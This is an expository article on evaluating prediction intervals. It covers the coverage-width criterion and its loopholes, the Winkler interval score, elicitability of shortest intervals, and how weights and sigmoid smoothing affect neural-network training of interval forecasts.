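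With η = 50 and a 90% target, the penalty for covering nothing multiplies the width by about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, so intervals must be extremely close to zero width to score well. But for very narrow intervals, coverage is roughly proportional to width, so once coverage is below about 1/η (2% at η = 50, 10% at η = 10), narrowing them further lowers CWC. A network that starts with bounds far from the data, and so covers almost none of it, can therefore improve its score step by step by shrinking its intervals to zero width.

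Reports differ on how often networks produce the zero-width solution. Pearce and colleagues found that it happened "occasionally", whereas Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019) write in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* that it happens frequently with the original LUBE method. Zero-width intervals are at least easy to spot.

### Pinson and Tastu's counterexample

CWC also has a less visible problem, which affects intervals that meet the coverage target. Khosravi and co-authors had used CWC both to tune wind power intervals and to compare their method with others. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, objected that the score is not proper, meaning that a forecaster can get a better value than the perfect forecast would.

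In their example, every outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with density

g(x) = 12 (x − ½)²

The density is zero in the middle and highest at both ends, so a plot of it is U-shaped. The probability of an outcome below x is

G(x) = 4 (x − ½)³ + ½

The ideal equal-tailed 90% interval runs from the point where G is 0.05 to the point where G is 0.95. Solving 4 (x − ½)³ = ±0.45 gives x = ½ ± 0.483, so the interval is [0.017, 0.983]. Because it covers exactly 90%, there is no shortfall and CWC equals the width, 0.966.

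Now suppose a forecaster ignores all this and picks each interval at random. With probability 0.9 the interval is the whole range [0, 1], which always contains the outcome. Otherwise it is the single value 0.5, which almost never matches the outcome. Coverage is again 90%, but the average width is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. CWC is therefore 0.9, so the random forecast scores better than the perfect one.

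The trick works because of the shape of the density. So many outcomes lie close to the ends that widening the ideal interval to the full range adds only 0.034 to its width but ten points to its coverage. The forecaster can then give up those ten points by leaving out one interval in ten, which saves a full unit of width each time. The choice of an equal-tailed interval doesn't explain the result, because the shortest single interval with 90% coverage, which runs from 0 to 0.964, also loses.

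The same trick fails with a bell-shaped density. A forecaster who issued 95% normal intervals on 94.7% of days and a single point on the rest would also cover 90%, but the average width would be 3.71σ, compared with 3.29σ for a 90% interval every day. Raising coverage from 90% to 95% on most days adds more width than the single-point days save.

The problem in the counterexample also arises without randomness or an unusual density, because real forecasts differ in difficulty. In the earlier example of settled and unsettled days, CWC gives a better score to the intervals that cover only 84% on unsettled days than to those that cover 90% on each kind of day, because the first set is narrower on average.

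Both problems arise because CWC uses coverage only as one pooled share. It doesn't depend on which forecasts missed or by how much, so a forecaster can gain coverage where it adds little width and give it up where it would add a lot. Neither η nor the multiplication causes this. Once coverage reaches the target, CWC is the average width, and any criterion that combines average width with overall coverage has the same weakness. Proper scores avoid it by scoring each interval against its own outcome.

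Training can exploit this loophole without anyone intending it. Kabir and colleagues describe networks trained on width and coverage alone whose intervals stay narrow in critical situations, such as sudden rises and falls, and miss the actual value by a large distance. Grid operators most need the interval to contain the actual value in these situations.

Pinson and Tastu conclude that comparisons based on CWC can't settle which intervals are better. The published rankings may still be right, since the methods may have spread their misses in similar ways. But LUBE trains on CWC, so it has an advantage when CWC is used to compare it with methods that don't.

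### The reply and the later variants

The journal published two comments and a reply in July 2014. The other comment, *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”* by Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014), also discussed LUBE, while commending its inventors for exploring probabilistic forecasts of wind power. In their reply, *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*, Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) briefly addressed how CWC had affected the quality of their published intervals, and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate intervals.

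Khosravi and Nahavandi were also among the co-authors of the 2019 paper by Kabir and colleagues, which calls optimisation with the original form "controversial" and goes through its successors. One, from Khosravi's group, adds the penalty to the width:

W + exp(η × s), with the second term only below the nominal level

Zero-width intervals now get a huge penalty instead of a perfect score. However, the score still jumps by 1 at the smallest shortfall in coverage. The interval from the lowest to the highest outcome in the data has a normalised width of 1, so it scores better than any set of intervals whose coverage falls even slightly short, however useful they are.

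Another version subtracts 1 from the exponential, which removes the jump. Near the target, it then behaves like the one-sided penalty with a λ of 50 on normalised width. If σ is a quarter of the range of outcomes, any λ above about 2.4 gives exactly 90% coverage, so η again doesn't affect the ideal interval.

*Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (Yao, Araki and Iwata, 2026) introduced another version, which keeps the multiplication but drops the 1 in the brackets. The Python package MAPIE, which builds intervals by conformal prediction, has a version that rewards narrow intervals and penalises coverage above or below the target, so higher values are better. The table applies each version to Pinson and Tastu's example, with η = 50 and a 90% target, where c is coverage.

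| Version | Smallest shortfall | Zero-width intervals | Ideal intervals | Random forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W × (1 + exp(ηs)) | doubles the score | 0 (perfect) | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| W + exp(ηs) | adds 1 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| W + exp(ηs) − 1 | almost no effect | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| W × exp(ηs) | almost no effect | 0 (perfect) | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| (1 − W) × exp(−η(c − 0.9)²), higher is better | almost no effect | almost 0 (worst) | 0.03 | 0.10 |

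The random forecast wins under all five variants. Each variant fixes the jump, the collapse to zero width, or both, but they all still measure pooled coverage. MAPIE's version gives the random forecast about three times the score of the ideal intervals.

Some versions of the criterion partly address this problem by also measuring how far missed outcomes lie from their intervals. Kabir and colleagues add this failure distance to width and coverage, and *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (2025) uses a similar criterion to judge intervals for patients' vital signs. In Pinson and Tastu's example, the average distance among misses is 0.375 for the random forecast and less than 0.01 for the ideal intervals. Averaged over all forecasts, the distances are 0.0375 and 0.0009. The ideal intervals therefore score better if the criterion weights average failure distance at least 1.8 times as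 heavily as width, and worse otherwise, so the result still depends on the choice of weight.

### Where the criterion is still in use

The best evidence in favour of CWC comes from a benchmark, *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, in which Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) simulated perfectly calibrated normal forecasts for 16 real datasets. They then introduced errors in four ways, such as shrinking every standard deviation by 10%, and checked whether each metric became at least 3% worse. In the most realistic test, which had errors in both the means and the standard deviations and was repeated 100 times, CWC with η = 50 detected the errors most consistently, while most proper scores did poorly.

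The 3% threshold helps to explain this. For 95% normal intervals, shrinking the standard deviation by 10% reduces coverage to 92.2%, which raises CWC from W to 4.5 W. The interval score, a proper score, gets only 2.2% worse, which is below the threshold. CWC is sensitive to accidental undercoverage, but nobody in this test had tuned the forecasts to score well on it, which is when its loopholes matter. Wibbeke and colleagues also warn that badly calibrated regions can cancel out in the overall coverage. They recommend a different metric, which compares predicted and actual errors within groups of forecasts and needs no η.

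Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, use the original CWC as their main metric, with η = 50 and the nominal level set to 100%. This setting prevents the random forecast from scoring well, because its coverage is then 10 points too low and its CWC rises to 134. But requiring 100% coverage makes the score depend heavily on the most extreme outcome and on the number of test cases, since each extra case is another chance of a miss that doubles the score.

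In MAPIE, the criterion can be gamed if η is badly chosen. The example in its documentation has five forecasts, four of which contain the outcome, a 90% target and η = 0.01. The score is 0.69, almost exactly 1 minus the normalised width, because such a small η makes the coverage error almost irrelevant. Five zero-width intervals that missed every outcome would score 0.99. The documentation also reverses the effect of η. It recommends a high η for narrow intervals and a negative one for high coverage, but in the formula a higher η penalises coverage errors more and a negative η rewards them, so zero-width intervals that miss every outcome would get the best score.

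A large η removes this problem but not the squared penalty's bias towards undercoverage. For a normal forecast and a range of outcomes ten times σ, the MAPIE score is best at about 85% coverage for η = 10 and 89% for η = 50. The score is safest for comparing intervals that a conformal method has already adjusted to the nominal level. The exponential factor is then close to 1 for all of them, so the score ranks them by width alone, which still favours methods that narrow their intervals on the difficult cases.

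Yao and colleagues use their version only to choose how smooth an interval's bounds should be. They estimate the shortest interval that contains half of the outcomes, for example to show how levels of the hormones cortisol and melatonin vary during a baby's first ten days. The bounds are two smooth curves. They choose the smoothing parameter from a fixed list by cross-validation, picking the value with the lowest average criterion on the held-out data. They set η to 20, so that slightly low coverage is acceptable if the intervals are much shorter. At this setting, a shortfall of one percentage point is acceptable only if it makes the intervals about 18% shorter.

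Most of the objections don't apply to this use. The curves come from minimising the pinball loss, a proper score for quantiles, so the list is unlikely to contain zero-width or random intervals, and the criterion has no jump here. Sampling error still matters. If each held-out part has 100 observations, the standard error of measured coverage is 5 points, and a chance shortfall of that size multiplies the score by 2.7. A chance excess of the same size doesn't reduce the score, so the average over the parts favours intervals that cover too much. Among normal intervals that differ only in width, those with a true coverage of about 58% would have the best expected score, although the target is 50%. The criterion also can't detect curves that are too smooth to follow a sudden change if extra coverage elsewhere makes up for the misses.

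*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* addresses the noise by allowing for sampling error before it applies any coverage penalty. With 200 forecasts and a 90% target, the penalty begins only when coverage falls below 86.5%. The paper rejects CWC as hard to interpret and attaches the penalty to the interval score instead, where it adds to the score for each missed outcome in proportion to how far the outcome falls outside the interval.

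## The interval score and the weight built into it

Criteria that add failure distance to width need a weight to balance the two. The interval score has the same two ingredients, but the nominal level sets their relative weight. Robert Winkler proposed it in 1972, and many papers call it the Winkler score. For a forecast interval from l to u and an outcome y, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

where d is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval: l − y if it is too low, y − u if it is too high, and 0 if it is inside. Lower scores are better, and a set of forecasts gets the average of its scores. For 90% intervals, 2/α is 20, so an outcome 1 °C outside the interval costs as much as 20 °C of extra width.

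In Pinson and Tastu's example, the ideal intervals score 0.966 + 20 × 0.0009 = 0.98, and the random forecast scores 0.9 + 20 × 0.0375 = 1.65.

The weather service's ten intervals have an average width of 6.0 °C. Two outcomes fell outside, by 1 °C on day 3 and by 2 °C on day 9, which adds a penalty of 20 × 3 / 10 = 6.0, for a score of 12.0. Moving every bound out by one degree lowers the score to 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0. Moving them out by two degrees gives 10.0 + 0 = 10.0, and the score is also 10.0 for any amount in between. Each degree of widening on both sides adds 2 to the width and removes 2 from the penalty for each outcome still outside. Widening therefore lowers the score while two outcomes are outside, leaves it unchanged while one is, and raises it when none are. If the service can only move every bound by the same amount, the interval score is lowest when 10% of outcomes fall outside,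 which is the nominal level.

### Why the best bounds are quantiles

The same reasoning works for a single forecast. Let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is at most x. Suppose the forecaster raises the upper bound by a tiny amount ε. The width grows by ε whatever happens. If the outcome lies above u, which has probability 1 − F(u), the miss gets shorter by ε and the penalty falls by (2/α) × ε. The expected score changes by

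ε − (2/α)(1 − F(u)) ε

Raising the bound is worthwhile as long as the probability of an outcome above it is greater than α/2. The argument for the lower bound is the mirror image, so at the minimum

F(l) = α/2 and F(u) = 1 − α/2

The expected interval score is lowest when the endpoints are the two quantiles that define the equal-tailed interval. As the upper endpoint u rises, fewer outcomes remain above it, so each further step reduces the expected penalty by less. The expected score therefore has a single valley, and a search cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum.

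The factor 2/α also follows from the derivation. If the penalty per unit missed is c, the best interval leaves a probability of 1/c on each side and covers 1 − 2/c, so a coverage of 1 − α requires c = 2/α.

| Penalty per unit missed | Coverage of the best interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 40 | 95% |
| 200 | 99% |

Choosing a nominal level therefore also sets the weight in the score. Someone who asks for 90% intervals but scores them with a penalty of 40 on each side is actually rewarding 95% intervals. The two sides can have different penalties, as Askanazi and colleagues explain, provided that their reciprocals add up to α. For 90% intervals, a penalty of 40 for outcomes below the interval and 13.3 for outcomes above it leaves 2.5% below and 7.5% above. The usual penalty of 2/α on each side treats both directions alike.

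The result also follows from the pinball loss, the proper score for a single quantile. For a quantile at level τ, the penalty is τ for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls short. The pinball loss of l at level α/2 plus that of u at level 1 − α/2 equals α/2 times the interval score. Minimising this sum therefore minimises the interval score, which is proper because each pinball loss is. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) splits the score into a penalty for predicting too high, a penalty for predicting too low, and the width. Reporting these parts separately is useful because a lower score can come from shorter intervals, smaller misses or both, as *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) points out.

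### Why the interval does not collapse

Minimizing J, which is width minus λ times coverage, puts the bounds where the density is 1/λ. The peak density falls as σ grows, and once it is below 1/λ the best interval has zero width. Minimizing the interval score instead puts the bounds where the probability in each tail is α/2. Probabilities have no unit and don't shrink as σ grows, so for a normal forecast the best interval is always μ ± zσ. With σ = 7, where a λ of 17.1 gave zero width, the interval score for 95% intervals gives a width of 27.4.

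The score itself scales in the same way. The smallest expected score for a normal outcome is

(4/α) φ(z) σ

which for 90% intervals is 4.13σ, made up of 3.29σ of width and 0.84σ of penalty. A forecaster who reports only the mean, with zero width, can expect a score of 16.0σ, almost four times as high at any σ. In J, a miss costs λ however far away the outcome is, so giving up on a difficult case has a fixed price. In the interval score the price of giving up grows with the uncertainty.

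An interval of zero width can be right if a single value has enough probability. If 97% of days in a desert are dry, the 5% and 95% quantiles of daily rainfall are both zero, and the interval from 0 to 0 has the lowest expected score. It covers 97% of outcomes, which is more than the nominal 90%.

Because each interval answers for its own outcome, the score also stops a forecaster from taking coverage away from difficult cases. Here are the three sets of 90% intervals for settled days (σ = 1 °C) and unsettled days (σ = 3 °C) again, now with their expected interval scores:

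| Intervals | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Same width every day | 7.69 °C | 10.53 |
| 90% on each kind of day | 6.58 °C | 8.25 |
| Smallest average width at 90% overall | 6.27 °C | 8.58 |

The narrowest set saves 0.31 °C of width on average, but its misses on unsettled days cost more than that.

The last two scores differ by only 4%, which points to a practical weakness: the score changes little near the best interval. For a normal outcome and a 90% target, an interval that covers only 80% has an expected score 8% above the minimum, and one that covers 95% has a score 4% above it. At 70% or 99% coverage, the excess is about 26%. The model with the lowest interval score may therefore have coverage some way from the nominal level, especially if the models differ in other respects. This helps explain why some researchers add a separate coverage term.

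### Which intervals a score can single out

Brehmer and Gneiting describe a family of scores that are lowest at the two quantiles. Each replaces l, u and y in the interval score with g(l), g(u) and g(y), where g is an increasing function. Up to rescaling, the interval score is the only one that treats the two sides alike and stays the same when the interval and the outcome shift together. This is still true if the shift condition is replaced by the requirements that the score double when all values double and that it be smooth in the bounds.

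A user may have a reason to give these properties up. *QuantSightBench* asks language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from the news, with answers that range from fractions to more than 100,000. Under the plain interval score, the questions with the largest numbers would dominate the average, so the benchmark takes logarithms first. An interval from 100 to 200 then counts as wide as one from 1 million to 2 million. The best forecast is still the interval between the same two quantiles, because the logarithm is an increasing function and so the quantiles of the logged outcome are the logs of the original quantiles. However, the score doesn't work for outcomes that are zero or negative, and a lower bound of zero makes the width infinite.

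The logarithmic score showed differences that coverage alone would have hidden. All 11 models fell short of 90% coverage, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same coverage, 74.6% and 75.3%, but GPT-5.1 scored clearly better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0% and scored poorly because its intervals were wide and still missed many outcomes.

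Scores that agree on the best forecast can disagree about two imperfect ones. Suppose two questions have outcomes of 10 and 10,000. Forecaster A gives the intervals 5 to 20 and 9,000 to 11,000, and forecaster B gives 9 to 11 and 7,000 to 14,000. All four intervals contain the outcome. A does better on the plain score, with a total width of 2,015 against 7,002, but B does better on the logarithmic score, with a total log width of 0.89 against 1.59. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) summarizes Patton's general result that such reversals can occur whenever a forecast comes from a wrong model, contains estimation error, or uses information that the other forecast lacks. In practice, at least one of these conditions nearly always holds. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) therefore advises evaluators to choose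 the score before they look at the data and to tell the forecasters which one they chose.

An expected score in this family exists only if the outcome has a finite mean, and discrete outcomes can cause ties. In an example by Brehmer and Gneiting, the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the target is 80%. The intervals from 1 to 2, from 0 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 3 all have an expected score of 3, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. Each extra unit of width adds 1 to the score and reduces the expected penalty by 1, so the score gives no reason to prefer the shortest interval or the one with the highest coverage.

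A bigger restriction is that all these scores target equal-tailed intervals. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some score has its lowest expected value exactly there. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the shortest interval with a given coverage isn't elicitable for broad classes of distributions. One of their examples, which they take from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash, shows why. With a 90% target, consider two possible distributions:

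- Under P, 90% of the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 1.
- Under Q, 90% is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the rest between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.

If the outcome instead comes from Q with a small probability q and from P otherwise, the interval from 0 to 1 covers slightly less than 90%. The shortest interval with at least 90% coverage is then the one from 0 to 2, however small q is. If a score always singled out the shortest interval, the expected score of 0 to 1 would have to be better than that of 0 to 2 by some margin under P, and worse under every such mixture. But the expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under P and Q, so the margin changes gradually with q and can't reverse as soon as q leaves zero. Therefore no such score exists.

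The proof needs distributions with gaps or sudden steps, and Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a score for the shortest interval might exist for mixtures of normal distributions. For a symmetric distribution with one peak, the shortest and equal-tailed intervals are the same, so the question doesn't arise. Brehmer and Gneiting also show that no score singles out all the intervals that have the right coverage. But if the user fixes the width and wants the interval of that width most likely to contain the outcome, counting hits is a valid score, and essentially the only one.

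### What the score does to the shortest interval

Askanazi and colleagues give an example of how the interval score treats a forecaster who reports the shortest interval. The outcome lies between 0 and 1 and follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10, whose density is highest at 0 and falls steadily towards 1. The nominal level is 75%, so the penalty is 8 times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval.

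| Interval | Width | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, from 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Equal-tailed with both bounds too high, from 0.02 to 0.21 | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

The second interval is wider and covers less than it should, but it still gets the better score. The shortest interval misses only on the high side, where the distribution has a long tail and outcomes can land far from the bound. The interval score is best when only 12.5% of outcomes exceed the upper bound, but 25% exceed the shortest interval's upper bound of 0.13. The correct equal-tailed interval, from 0.013 to 0.188, scores 0.255, so the second interval is much closer to the target than the shortest interval is.

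Whether this ranking is a defect depends on what the evaluator asked for. If the evaluator asked for an equal-tailed interval, the ranking is reasonable, since the first forecaster gave a different kind of interval. If the evaluator asked only for "a 75% interval", the forecaster who gave the narrowest interval with the correct coverage has lost to one who got the coverage wrong. Askanazi and colleagues have this second situation in mind, where an evaluator receives two series of intervals with a stated nominal level and doesn't know which quantiles the forecasters aimed for.

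Askanazi and colleagues set two requirements for a loss function. First, it should trade width against coverage, avoid Casella's paradox and be lowest at the shortest interval with the right coverage. Second, evaluators should be able to compute it without knowing the true distribution or the forecasters' quantiles. Width-plus-hit losses fail because the right λ depends on the distribution. The interval score passes when the outcome is normal, since the shortest and central intervals are then the same, but it generally fails for lopsided distributions. An evaluator who knew that the forecaster was aiming for the 0% and 75% quantiles could set the penalty above the interval to 4 and the one below it as high as they liked. The shortest interval would then have the lowest loss, at 0.21 against at least 0.22 for the others. But the evaluator would have to know the shape of the distribution to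 know that these are the right quantiles. Askanazi and colleagues called the problem "perhaps unsolvable", and Brehmer and Gneiting's result two years later confirmed this for most practical purposes.

Brehmer and Gneiting recommend asking for equal-tailed intervals and scoring them with the interval score. An equal-tailed interval for a waiting time can also be turned into one for its logarithm or square by converting the bounds, which doesn't work for shortest intervals. Askanazi and colleagues instead advise issuing whole distributions, which evaluators can compare with the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The two approaches are close when forecasters report quantiles at several levels, as they did in the M5 competition on retail sales and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, because averaging interval scores over those levels comes close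 to scoring a whole distribution.

A user who has only the two bounds has to assume something about the shape of the forecast distribution. If it is normal, for example, the midpoint of a 90% interval is the mean, and the width divided by 3.29 is σ.

### Adding a coverage term anyway

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Prediction Intervals of Wind Power Generation*, combined the interval score with a coverage term. Pierre Pinson, whose counterexample to CWC appeared in the same year, was one of the co-authors, and the paper rejects CWC as a measure of overall quality. Their argument for adding coverage is that the interval score can't show how much of a result comes from reliability and how much from sharpness, and that reliability should come first. Their objective is

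γ × |coverage error| + λ × normalised interval score

summed over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals. The normalisation divides the interval score by that of the widest possible interval, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the widest one 1. Both weights, γ and λ, are 1.

The meaning of a weight of 1 depends on the normalisation. With this weight, one percentage point of coverage error counts as much as 1% of the score of the widest interval. If that interval runs from zero output to full capacity, one point equals 0.525 megawatts of interval score at a 52.5-megawatt wind farm and 0.345 megawatts at a 34.5-megawatt one. Wan and colleagues say that reliability deserves priority, but they don't explain why a weight of 1 should express that priority, and they report no results for other weights.

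The forecasting model is an extreme learning machine, a neural network with one hidden layer whose input weights stay at random values, so only the output weights need fitting. Wan and colleagues first fitted these to artificial bounds, made by moving each past outcome up and down by a fixed percentage. They then improved the weights with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate sets of weights move towards the best ones found so far. This method needs no derivatives, so it suits an objective that involves counting hits.

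They tested the model on two Australian wind farms, Challicum Hills in Victoria and Starfish Hill in South Australia, forecasting output one hour ahead from past output alone. The test periods were March to August 2010 and January to May 2010. There were five benchmarks:

- climatology, the distribution of all past output
- a normal distribution with a constant mean and variance
- persistence, a normal distribution centred on the latest measurement
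- exponential smoothing, which gives recent measurements and recent errors more influence
- quantile regression, which estimates each bound as a quantile

At the 90% level, the new method covered 90.80% of outcomes at Challicum Hills and 90.91% at Starfish Hill, closer to the nominal level than any benchmark. At all three levels, its coverage error was below one percentage point on both farms, and it had the best interval score in every case. The test periods contain about 4,400 and 3,600 hourly forecasts, so even if misses were independent, the standard errors would be about 0.45 and 0.5 percentage points. The measured coverage is consistent with a true coverage of 90% or slightly more.

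The results show that the method works but give little evidence that the coverage term was responsible. Quantile regression, which usually minimises the pinball loss and so has no coverage term, was almost as reliable, but its structure differs from the neural network's. Training the same network with γ = 0 would have shown whether the coverage term made the difference.

### When the extra weight has no effect

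If the model is flexible enough to produce the true α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles in every case, the best intervals are the same for any positive γ. Those quantiles have the lowest expected interval score. They also give exactly the nominal coverage, so the coverage error is zero, its minimum. They therefore minimise any sum of the two terms with positive weights.

The interval score is essential to this argument because it identifies the right intervals among the many sets with zero coverage error, which include Pinson and Tastu's random forecast. Average width can't replace it, because adding width to coverage error would combine two terms with no shared minimum. Zero width minimizes the first term but not the second.

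The weight starts to matter when the model can't express the true quantiles. In a small example, two kinds of case are equally common, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 in both. The model correctly assumes 1 for the first kind but wrongly assumes 3 for the second. It issues the interval μ ± k × (assumed standard deviation) with a target coverage of 90%, and only the multiplier k can be tuned.

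Changing k moves the bounds three times as far in the second kind of case as in the first. Setting the derivative of the expected interval score with respect to k to zero gives

(miss rate in first kind + 3 × miss rate in second kind) / 4 = α

The solution is k ≈ 0.885, with miss rates of 37.6% and 0.8%. Their weighted average is 10%, as the condition requires, but the plain average is 19%, so the intervals cover only 81% of outcomes. Correct average coverage needs k ≈ 1.28. Adding λ × |coverage error| to the interval score moves the choice between these two values:

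| λ | k | Coverage, first kind | Coverage, second kind | Overall coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.885 | 62% | 99% | 81% | 5.63 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 72% | almost 100% | 86% | 5.75 |
| 11.4 or more | 1.28 | 80% | almost 100% | 90% | 6.07 |

Tuning on the interval score alone would leave coverage nine points below the stated 90%, even though the score is proper. The trade is reasonable, because at k = 1.28 the intervals for the second kind of case are 7.7 wide when 3.3 would be enough, and shortening them means losing coverage in the first kind. A user who needs the stated 90% to hold on average will still prefer the last row. Neither choice is close to the true intervals, μ ± 1.645 in both kinds of case, which score 4.13. Correcting the assumed standard deviations would improve the score far more than any choice of λ.

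The outcome also depends on which setting the tuner can change. If the tuner could move both bounds outward or inward by a fixed amount instead of scaling the intervals, minimizing the interval score would give exactly 90% overall coverage, as in the weather service's example, because the bounds of every interval would move by the same distance.

*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* adds an undercoverage penalty to the interval score. This penalty also has a weight, a growth factor that the paper sets to 2 by hand to put a reasonably large emphasis on undercoverage. With 200 forecasts and a measured coverage of 80%, it raises the penalty for each unit missed from 20 to about 38. In the multiplier example, this is enough to move the choice to the point where the extra penalty stops. That point is k ≈ 1.28 (90% coverage) with a very large test set, and k ≈ 1.10 (86.5% coverage) with 200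 forecasts because of the allowance for sampling error. The coverage then depends on this allowance, and the exact growth factor hardly matters.

When data are scarce, the weight can matter even if the model is right. Suppose the true standard deviations are 1 and 3, as the model assumes, and the tuner has 200 forecasts, half of each kind. Choosing k by the interval score gives the wider cases three times as much influence, while choosing it by measured coverage counts all cases equally. The target is k = 1.645 either way. The true coverage of the resulting intervals has a standard error of about 2.4 points with the interval score and 2.1 points with measured coverage, and the two results typically differ by about one point. The weight on coverage error determines which method is used, so its effect is smaller than the sampling error of either method. Flexible models such as neural networks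 can also overfit the pinball loss when samples are small.

### Weights inside the score

Changing the factor 2/α also removes the shared minimum. Lin, Handley and Sadek (2016), in *Interval Prediction of Short-Term Traffic Volume Based on Extreme Learning Machine*, adapted the wind power method to car traffic over the Peace Bridge from Canada into the United States. They used 900 hourly counts from the first two months of 2014, 600 to fit the model and 300 to test it. They set the weights on coverage error and on the normalised score to 1, and present this as a difference from the wind power study, although Wan and colleagues used the same values.

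Their version of the score has two more weights inside it:

w₁ × α × width + w₂ × distance outside the interval

This is a multiple of the interval score if w₂ is twice w₁. Lin and colleagues instead tuned the weights separately for each nominal level and observed that a larger w₁ gives narrower intervals and a larger w₂ gives wider ones.

| Nominal level | w₁ | w₂ | Cost of a unit missed, relative to a unit of width | Same ratio in the interval score |
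|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 20 |
| 95% | 11 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 40 |
| 99% | 12 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 200 |

When the score penalizes a one-unit miss less than two units of width, narrowing an interval around the median always lowers the expected score, because at most half of the outcomes lie beyond either bound. On its own, this version of the score is therefore lowest at zero width for all three levels, and only the coverage term keeps the intervals from shrinking to nothing.

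The published results confirm that the distance part had almost no influence. At the 90% level, 29 of the 300 test outcomes fell outside the network's intervals, by an average of 34 vehicles. With the weights above, these misses contribute about 0.3 to the average score before normalisation, and the width contributes about 154. The objective is then practically the same as

average width + λ × |coverage error|

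and the reported figures imply a λ of about 1,400 vehicles at the 90% level, 1,550 at 95% and 7,100 at 99%. The widths of the network's intervals suggest a σ of about 77 vehicles, so the thresholds above which an absolute penalty gives a normal forecast exactly the nominal coverage are roughly 750, 1,300 and 5,300. The tuned weights are above all three. That fits the coverage on the test data, which was 90.33%, 95% and 99.33%. Tuning w₁ by hand for each level mostly did the job that the factor 2/α does automatically in the interval score.

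The objective also affects which method looks best. Lin and colleagues compared the network with a standard time-series model, which did worst throughout, and a Kalman filter, which updates its forecast with every new observation. At the 90% level the results were:

| Method | Coverage | Average width (vehicles) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90.33% | 256 | 0.183 |
| Kalman filter | 87% | 205 | 0.172 |

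The Kalman filter wins by a small margin, although Lin and colleagues emphasise that only the network reached the nominal coverage. Under the interval score, the network gets 256 + 65 = 321. The Kalman filter would beat that if the 13% of outcomes it missed fell, on average, less than about 45 vehicles outside its intervals. Lin and colleagues give these distances only for the network, so we can't tell which method does better under a proper score.

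## Weights in the training of neural networks

Wan and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which can handle a count of hits, but most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training software calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters moved by a tiny amount, moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. (Engineers also call these parameters "weights", but here a weight is always the λ that balances coverage against width.) Gradient descent needs a loss that changes gradually as the parameters change, but coverage is a count of hits, so it changes in jumps.

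### Why coverage needs smoothing

Suppose an upper bound is 19.3 °C and the nearest outcomes are 19.0 and 19.6 °C. Raising the bound to 19.4 adds width but captures no new outcome. Coverage jumps when a bound crosses an outcome and has zero slope everywhere else, while the slope of the width with respect to the upper bound is always 1. Gradient descent on a sum of the two therefore responds only to the width and shrinks every interval.

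Pearce and colleagues show how gradient descent can miss the minimum of a loss, using a network with one adjustable parameter. The network issues an interval for ten evenly spaced outcomes, with the lower bound fixed at 0.15 and a target coverage of 80%. The loss is correctly lowest when the upper bound is 0.9, but gradient descent lowers the bound from either side of that value, so training goes past it and the interval keeps shrinking. Khosravi and colleagues had concluded that gradient descent could not minimise CWC, and later users of LUBE kept to search methods such as simulated annealing.

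The remedy is to replace each hit or miss with a number that changes smoothly between 0 and 1:

hit ≈ sigmoid(s(y − l)) × sigmoid(s(u − y)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

An outcome well inside the interval counts as almost 1, one well outside as almost 0, and one exactly on a bound as one half. The smoothing setting s (unrelated to the shortfall s in CWC) determines how wide the grey area around each bound is. It also affects the intervals. Suppose the forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 0.25, and training brings the smoothed coverage to exactly 95%:

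| s | True coverage | Width | Outcomes within 2/s of a bound, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 1.22 | 10 |
| 40 | 95.4% | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 160 | 95.0% | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| 1,600 | 95.0% | 0.98 | 0.1 |

With a small s, many captured outcomes count as partial misses, so the network has to widen its intervals to compensate, as it would with a heavier weight on coverage. A large s measures coverage accurately, but then moving a bound slightly changes the measured coverage only through outcomes very close to that bound. At s = 160, about one outcome in a batch of 100 is close enough, and at 1,600 most batches have none.

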